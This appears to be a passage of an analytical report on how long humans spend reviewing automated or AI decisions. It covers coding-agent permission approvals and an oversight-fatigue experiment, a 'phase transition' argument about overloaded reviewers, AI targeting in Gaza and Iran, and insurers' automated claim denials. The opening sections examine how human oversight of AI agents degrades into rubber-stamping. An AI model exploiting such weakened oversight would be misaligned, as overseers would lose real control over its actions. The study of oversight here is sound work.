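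That can be a sensible way to use scarce time if the difficult changes are easy to identify. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 28.3 percent of 33,707 agent-written pull requests merged instantly, while others led to long exchanges that the agent sometimes abandoned. Using simple features such as file types and the size of the change, a model selected a fifth of the pull requests, which contained 69 percent of the high-effort ones. Review effort is a different measure from risk, however, because a small change that merges instantly can still contain a serious mistake.

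### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command, open a file or install software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code, so a later review of the code can miss them.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, similarly found that users interrupted Claude Code after only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of prompts but asked for corrections after about 46 percent. People clearly object when they care about the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based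 on research with software practitioners, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving.

Anthropic used a seeded error, a known mistake placed among ordinary cases, to test whether people read the requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

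The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. The testers who got through fifty requests may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Anthropic used the results to justify letting the automatic check decide most requests by default in new sessions on several of its plans from August 2026. Users no longer spend time reviewing those requests.

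### Gradual decline or sudden failure

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the quality of review drops abruptly, not gradually, when reviewers are overloaded, a change they call a "phase transition". They compare G, the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. As long as G does not exceed H, the reviewer can understand each decision. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and people approve decisions based on substitutes such as passed tests.

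Romanchuk and Bondar assume that each decision needs its own approval, that nobody is responsible for whole batches, and that the organisation values speed over depth. Their argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. They do not estimate τ, and say they don't need to, because a large enough volume will exceed the threshold for any fixed human capacity.

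That is true, but it shows only that review must fail at some volume, not that it fails suddenly. Sudden failure is more plausible for a single case than for a whole workload. A reviewer who needs five minutes to understand a change may learn almost nothing useful in one minute. But if some changes need ten minutes and others thirty seconds, a team with less and less time per change will become unable to judge the hard ones while it can still judge the easy ones. The ten reviewers with 3,600 cases could also read 360 properly and approve the rest unread, which would preserve a tenth of the review. A sudden collapse seems more likely if reviewers stop reading once they realise they can't keep up.

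The evidence does not show such a collapse, but it is a weak test. At the software company Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of the new code. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that Honeycomb had not reached their threshold, or that its reviewers no longer understood what they approved even though the software kept working. Without a value for τ or a way to measure understanding, it is hard to say what result would count against their claim. The catch rates of 17 and 5 percent in Anthropic's permission experiment are also inconclusive, because they fit a steady decline as well as a sudden drop.

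They also argue that adding automatic tests makes the problem worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. The fall in Claude Code's revert rate suggests that more automatic checking can coincide with fewer visible faults. This doesn't refute their argument, which is about whether anyone who approves a change understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

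They see three options: limit the rate of decisions to what people can verify, make someone responsible for batches or the whole system, or let the system act and hold the organisation liable. An organisation can face this choice without knowing whether there is a sharp threshold. If ten reviewers receive 3,600 cases a day and each case needs ten minutes, they can't give most of them that long.

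## Review times in military targeting

The best-known review time in military targeting is 20 seconds. It comes from one anonymous Israeli intelligence officer describing the early part of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Outsiders can seldom calculate review times because armies rarely disclose how many people check their targets or how many targets those people reject. Most of the other evidence consists of strike counts, exercises and estimates by individual officers.

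### Lavender and Gospel

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, reports interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned from data on known members and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists characteristics that could raise a score in this kind of system, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

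Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the system, or a closely related one, uses "positive unlabeled learning". With this method, some people in the training data are labeled as militants and everyone else is unlabeled, so the system has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names, according to Abraham's sources. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that officers were under constant pressure to find more targets and lowered the threshold on days when they had too few. The army therefore controlled how quickly Lavender recommended targets, and could have slowed it by raising the threshold if reviewers had too many names to check.

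Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. According to Human Rights Watch, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" (civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and its military said AI had helped select many of them. Abraham's 20-second figure is for the names Lavender produces, not Gospel's buildings.

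### Twenty seconds per name

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that the person held that rank and find out where he lived and when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of October 7, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank, which made the list of targets far too long for the old procedure.

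About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand several hundred people Lavender had flagged and concluded that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

B. described spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". B. checked that the target was a man, which B. said was easy to tell from a voice. The officers assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. If the target was a man, the army could bomb him, subject to an assessment of how many civilians the strike would kill. B. said they added "zero" value as a human, apart from a stamp of approval.

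The human work on a strike therefore took longer than 20 seconds. However, two of the sources said that in the early weeks the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, which would have made the second step quick as well. The 20-second figure also comes only from B. in Abraham's original report, although +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers". More than one source described the check itself, which matters more than how long it took.

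B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check caught none of these mistakes. An officer who listened to the man's voice for an hour would have missed them too, unless he had something to compare it with. For men whom Lavender had wrongly listed, the share of errors that reviewers caught (d in Naito's formula) was close to zero.

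Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten officers who each review for six hours a day could finish in about three and a half days. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 103 days, and a hundred officers would need about ten. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has shown that every name reached a reviewer or that 20 seconds was typical.

Fifty names at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so B.'s checks can't have filled much of a working day. This suggests that the army had some choice about how long to spend on them. One of Abraham's sources defended the policy, arguing that a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that for a junior militant the army should accept the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that would result.

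If the sample of several hundred represented the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such affiliation. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could differ from the sample's by about three percentage points through chance alone. The rate probably rose whenever officers lowered the threshold, because this added people who looked less like the known militants. The measured rate also depended on how the checkers defined a Hamas member. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

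B. offered a different defence, saying that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, since an angry reviewer with plenty of time may make worse decisions than a machine. But it supports letting the machine decide, and gives no reason to think that the 20-second check improved the machine's decisions.

### The Israeli military's reply

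The Israeli military (IDF) rejected these claims in a written response to the *Guardian*, which had received the accounts from +972. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, and require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

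The response describes what analysts must do but not how long they take. Its description of the directives could be accurate even if officers ignored them in the first weeks of the war.

The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. The officer emphasised that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used its tools in this war, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis published by the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

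### Elliott and Cox on the lawyers' time

In April 2024, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He concluded that the military was describing how the process was meant to work, while the officers were describing how it worked in practice. He also noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second review time.

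Elliott supported this with a calculation about lawyers. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran had said that the command responsible for Gaza had no more than about fifty lawyers. After allowing for shifts, other duties and people not yet mobilised, Elliott estimated that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and found it implausible that so few could keep up a diligent review.

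Ten lawyers provide 600 minutes of work in an hour, or almost 17 minutes for each of 36 targets. That is fifty times as long as B.'s check. It could be enough for a known rocket launch site with a complete file, but it could well be too short for a strike on a crowded apartment block, especially if the lawyer had to find the relevant facts first. The figure also depends on Elliott's guess of ten lawyers, and it would be lower if they also reviewed many targets that they rejected.

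An analyst has to establish that a man is a Hamas member or that a building is a weapons store. A lawyer then considers whether an attack would be lawful, usually based on the analyst's findings. If the analyst checked only that the target was male, the lawyer could spend 17 minutes reviewing a file on a man who had been misidentified. A short legal review might do little harm if the analyst had been thorough.

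The two figures also come from different periods. The 3,600 strikes took place in about the first four days of the war, whereas the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. The strike rate therefore can't confirm B.'s account.

Brian Cox, an academic and former US military lawyer, objected in the comments under Elliott's article. Cox had taken part in thousands of legal reviews of targets and had sometimes prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. But he argued that a lawyer need not review every target, because officers trained in the law of war can often apply it themselves. He said that having a lawyer read each file was feasible in a slower conflict, such as the later part of the war in Afghanistan, but might not be in Gaza. He called the suggestion that Israel's lawyers had not adequately reviewed targets pure conjecture, and objected to allegations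 of widespread war crimes that relied on unnamed sources.

Elliott replied that Israel cites legal review as evidence that its air strikes are lawful, so it is fair to ask how much review there was. He thought reviewers should have been especially careful so soon after October 7, when much of the country was grieving and furious. He defended the use of anonymous sources, partly because the military's statements matched much of what the sources said.

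Much of the dispute depends on how urgent the strikes were. Armies distinguish between "deliberate" targets, which they plan in advance, and "dynamic" ones, such as a rocket crew about to fire, which they could miss the chance to strike if the review takes too long. Elliott accepted that dynamic targets justify a shorter review, but believed that most of the 3,600 were not urgent and should have gone through the full process. Elliott had no list of the targets to confirm this, and Cox did not show that they were urgent.

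Cox's point about lawyers also affects how to interpret the 17 minutes. If lawyers read only half the files, they had an average of 33 minutes for each file they read, and the other half had no legal review.

### Maven in the US forces

The main American system is Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 and has the software company Palantir as its lead contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result without leaving the program. Analysts remain responsible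 for checking the models' labels.

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one US targeting officer estimated he or she could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time per target from 120 seconds to as little as 45. This is the closest American counterpart to B.'s 20 seconds, though it is an estimate of top speed and not a record of what happened in a war. The estimate also doesn't show how the officer had been using the 75 seconds saved. If they had been spent on switching between programs, the review may have been as good as before.

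According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Some decisions could be easy, such as dismissing an obviously wrong label, so the time spent before approving a strike could differ from this average.

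The more often Maven's labels are wrong, the more checking they need. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. But the officer's estimate of 80 targets an hour also dates from 2024, when reviewers would have had many mistakes to catch.

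### Strikes per hour in Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. According to senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before the system existed. Over 38 days, the total passed 13,000.

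A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer because reviewers work in parallel. If five people had been on duty throughout the day, each target could have had about seven minutes of their time. With a hundred people, it could have had almost two and a half hours.

Reviewers can also do much of the work before a war begins. Armies keep files on fixed sites such as bases and radar stations for years, and someone may have spent days reviewing a target that a missile hit in the first hour. But that work can be out of date by the time of the strike, so a long total review time doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the target recently. A strike count also leaves out the targets that reviewers rejected.

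The strike count also can't be used to calculate an override rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's model Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That number and CSIS's figure for strikes probably come from the same reports, which different writers worded differently, so comparing them doesn't show that commanders accepted nearly everything the AI proposed.

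The rate fell later, and 13,000 targets in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day. That is a third of the first day's number, so the same staff would have had three times as long for each target. The time pressure was probably worst at the start. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which found that staff had far less time to finalise targets during the opening assault than in past conflicts. With Maven's help, they built and vetted lists in minutes instead of hours. "Minutes" is vague, but it describes the time spent on checking rather than the time between strikes.

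### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

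The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, next to a naval base that appears to have been the intended target. According to Erfan's summary, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the whole compound as military. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, so the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

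At first, people familiar with the strike played down the role of AI and blamed people for the mistake, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Semafor explained that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared older satellite photographs with current ones. More time with the same file would probably not have saved the school, though a few minutes with a recent photograph might have.

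Later reports suggest that commanders could have ordered that comparison. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If so, the main failure came before any reviewer opened the file. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, also describes target vetting as optional.

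Bloomberg's September report described a larger role for AI. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told its reporters that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. In what resembles automation bias, some people at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

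Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. These additions do not show that the earlier version malfunctioned, because Maven may never have been designed to detect outdated records, in which case the mistake was to assume that it would.

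Some headlines went further than the findings. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, and according to the title of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the same investigation, Palantir's AI was the origin of it. Both articles describe AI as one of several contributing factors. None of these reports establishes whether Maven recommended the compound or merely displayed a target already in the database, and none gives the time anyone spent reviewing the site before approving the strike. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about AI's role in choosing targets, including at Minab.

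The staff cuts are better documented. They removed part of the Pentagon's review capacity shortly before a campaign that needed more of it. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year.

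The investigation has been slow. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the strike was still under investigation.

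### Whether faster targeting has to be less careful

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets in Iran, and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News. His statement addresses the fear that a machine could fire by itself, but not how carefully the people approving the strikes examined them.

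Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, makes a stronger case for speed. In an interview that CSIS quotes, he said that before these systems existed, staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and only about 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes would get three minutes of analysis. If software cut the collecting from 97 minutes to seven, each target would take ten minutes, and the team could handle ten times as many while still analysing each one for three minutes. A tenfold increase in strikes, such as CSIS reports for Iran, could therefore happen without reducing the time spent analysing each target.

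CSIS accepts this reasoning and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But Cukor's percentages are round numbers recalled from memory, and CSIS doesn't give the error rates from before and after Maven that would be needed to show that rigour had survived. Collecting and analysing may also be harder to separate than Cukor suggests. An analyst who has to search several systems by hand might come across a note that contradicts the main database. Software that gathers data automatically will find the note only if someone has connected the software to the right system, which nobody had done for Minab.

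Speed can also protect people, for instance by allowing a strike on a rocket launcher before it fires. Cox argued that better technology can reduce harm to civilians, and OPB reports that Israel's military makes the same claim for Gospel. RUSI's analysis found that the evidence from Gaza pointed more to speed than to accuracy. After Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. Checking a recent photograph is a relatively easy precaution to call feasible, and software that speeds up the check weakens the excuse for skipping it.

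An army can use the time such software saves to check each target more thoroughly, strike more targets, or employ fewer people. The 18th Airborne Corps showed in its exercises that it could manage with a hundredth of the staff. In Iran, US forces struck ten times as many targets in a day. Cukor's argument holds only if those forces also kept enough reviewers to spend three minutes on each target.

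## Review times in health insurance claims

The evidence on review times is better for health insurance claims than for military targeting because insurers time their own reviewers. Reporters have seen internal Cigna spreadsheets that track how many cases each doctor decided and how long each type of case took. However, the spreadsheets cover only one company in early 2022, and Cigna disputes what they mean.

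### Why a denial needs a doctor

An insurer may refuse a claim for administrative reasons, such as a missing code, or because it considers the treatment medically unnecessary for that patient. It can make the medical decision before treatment (prior authorization) or after the bill arrives.

At Cigna and other insurers, nurses can approve payment, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision on a medical denial. This is because a denial can have serious consequences for the patient, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). A mistaken approval mostly costs money. Regulators told ProPublica they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, review the coverage policy and use medical expertise.

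### How PXDX works

Cigna calls its program PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, created it with his team. Muney told ProPublica that Cigna had been paying many small claims without review because reviewing them cost more than paying them.

When a bill arrives, the software checks its codes against Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for each procedure, and Cigna pays if they match. Mismatches go to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide claims. The director can deny a whole batch with one electronic signature, without opening any patient's file.

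PXDX shows how little time a company may spend on a doctor's approval once software has sorted the cases. Because it is a simple rule system, not machine learning, it isn't evidence of how doctors respond to a model that makes unpredictable mistakes.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to add it. In an internal presentation, the company estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. The estimated saving was roughly $135 per refusal, while an ordinary medical review can cost up to a few hundred dollars. If a nurse and a doctor had read every file, the reviews could have cost more than the refusals saved.

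### What 1.2 seconds per claim adds up to

ProPublica's documents show that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PXDX in two months of 2022. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The former Cigna doctor who described denying "50 at a time" in ten seconds spent 0.2 seconds on each.

One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or roughly 60,000 a month. Even with no other work in a 160-hour month, this doctor could have spent at most about ten seconds on each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, a month's denials would have taken about 20 hours. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months. If all these figures cover the same period, three people signed most of the 300,000 denials.

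The ten-second maximum is more reliable than the 1.2-second average, because calculating it requires only a count of denials and the length of a working month. Even ten seconds is too short to read a medical record. The 1.2-second average depends on how Cigna measured the time, which ProPublica does not explain. It equals exactly 0.02 minutes, so it may be rounded.

In the same period, Cigna allowed four minutes for a prior authorization in its spreadsheets. At that pace, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 63 doctors. Cigna sent the spreadsheet to a little over 70 doctors. Muney acknowledged that reviewing each denial by hand would require hiring many more medical directors, and called that inefficient.

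### Cigna's reply

Cigna Healthcare, the company's health benefits business, published a detailed rebuttal:

- PXDX speeds up payments to doctors, and covers only about fifty low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings.
- Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through it, and the denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims.
- The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The treating doctor can appeal, or correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, which Cigna then pays automatically.
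- Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim.
- The software matches codes, and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning.
- Medicare and other insurers use similar processes. Cigna's medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor.
- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

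In a press release that makes many of the same points, Cigna Healthcare (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for the confusion.

Several of these points suggest that a hasty denial does limited harm, but they don't show how long the doctors spent on reviews. The percentages are also compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6 percent, the software would have processed about five million claims in two months.

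Resubmitting a claim helps when the treating doctor used the wrong code, but the doctor's office then has to find a mistake that Cigna's medical director might have found by opening the file. Resubmission does not help a patient whose correct diagnosis is missing from the list.

Muney contradicted the company's account that its doctors review the mismatches, telling ProPublica that PXDX claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". ProPublica also reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) admitted using PXDX to determine whether services were medically necessary, a decision that many states reserve for a doctor. It denied that PXDX is an "algorithm", though in ordinary usage the word covers any fixed procedure a computer follows. It also denied the paragraph of the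 complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure, but offered no other figure.

### Four minutes per case

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna until 2022, handled cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. The recommendations came from nurses rather than software, but Day faced a similar problem. A doctor could deny a request just by pasting in the wording the nurse had prepared. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close".

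The spreadsheets for early 2022 gave each type of case a "handle time". It was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, while Day and others described them as maximums.

Each doctor also had a score. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce the scores of 87 percent of the doctors by multiplying the number of cases by the handle times and dividing by the hours worked. In October 2020, Cigna gave Day a plan that required a score of at least 70 percent and warned that it might fire her if she failed. If Cigna used the same formula then, a doctor who handled only four-minute cases could spend up to 5.7 minutes on each and still meet the target.

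Day used the extra time to find errors. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. Day said that managers asked only how long she took, and that nobody would tell the doctors how often appeals overturned their decisions. A score based only on time penalizes careful reviewers for the extra minutes they take, even when they use them to catch errors.

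Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it does not let its doctors rubber-stamp denials. It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan how many doctors it needed, and that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because denials take longer. It also denied tying pay to handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager wrote that the number of cases handled was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. The email is evidence that doctors were under pressure to work quickly, but not that they were rewarded for denying claims.

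### How many denials patients appeal

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. A lawsuit described by Insurance Journal (2023) alleges that Cigna uses PXDX because it knows so few people will appeal.

No comparable figure has emerged for how many PXDX appeals succeed. For Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, the health research organisation KFF calculated that patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of prior authorization denials in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed denials. Appeals therefore changed just under a tenth of all denials. People are more likely to appeal strong cases and often send new documents when they do, so one cannot conclude that four-fifths of the unappealed denials were also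 mistakes.

An appeal can also repeat the original mistake. The patient in ProPublica's story first appealed to Cigna over a $350 test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. This doctor had apparently looked at the records, so the problem was the rule rather than a lack of time. The outside reviewer was the only one who disagreed with the refusal.

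### nH Predict and the Senate's findings

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, has faced similar accusations over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which began in November 2023, Medicare Advantage patients and their families allege that the company used the program in place of doctors to cut off payment for stays in nursing facilities. They alleged in their complaint that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions.

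In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict program in 2019. The Senate report put the rate at 10.9 percent in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Another finding from the report, cited by the software vendor Kaizen Automation, was that Humana denied post-acute requests at more than 16 times its overall denial rate.

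These figures suggest that automation and denials rose together, but they don't establish that the software caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its program, and the mix of patients may have changed during the pandemic. Post-acute care is also expensive, so an insurer might refuse it more often than other care even without software. Denial rates also don't show how long anyone spent on a case.

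### The lawsuits so far

Judge John Tunheim dismissed part of the UnitedHealth case in February 2025 (date from Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*), holding that federal law overrode several of the state-law claims. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the debt collection cases, the dispute is about whether a company provided the human involvement it had advertised.

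In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but not its source code. The company must also produce records going back to November 2017 on the pay, performance evaluations and discipline of its medical directors and care coordinators. If UnitedHealth set time targets like Cigna's, they would probably appear in those records.

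The case is still far from a verdict. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Class certification decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs object in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences passed over a year earlier.

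The main case against Cigna, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that PXDX was not involved in denying the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna's evidence was that it sends a separate letter after each PXDX denial and had no such letters for these three. According to Cigna's later filing, the ruling also dismissed all the plaintiffs' direct claims for unpaid benefits.

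Drozd let other plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and had competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The law firm Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR model to target waste* says the ruling held that automation without adequate human oversight could be a breach even though clinicians took part. A judge generally assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors spent reviewing claims or whether it was long enough.

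By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the arguments over class certification run from October 2026 to March 2027. Cigna faces a parallel class action over PXDX in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

### State laws on who may deny a claim

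The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung* rely partly on an older California law that requires a doctor who denies care as medically unnecessary to be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. A separate California rule requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. The state's former insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review of a few seconds meeting that standard. Neither rule sets a minimum review time.

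California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another competent, licensed professional must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. California sets deadlines for these decisions but no minimum review time.

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, is the law that most directly forbids what ProPublica described. It requires a medical director to individually review each medical denial, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Texas's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, bars the companies that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Neither law sets a review time.

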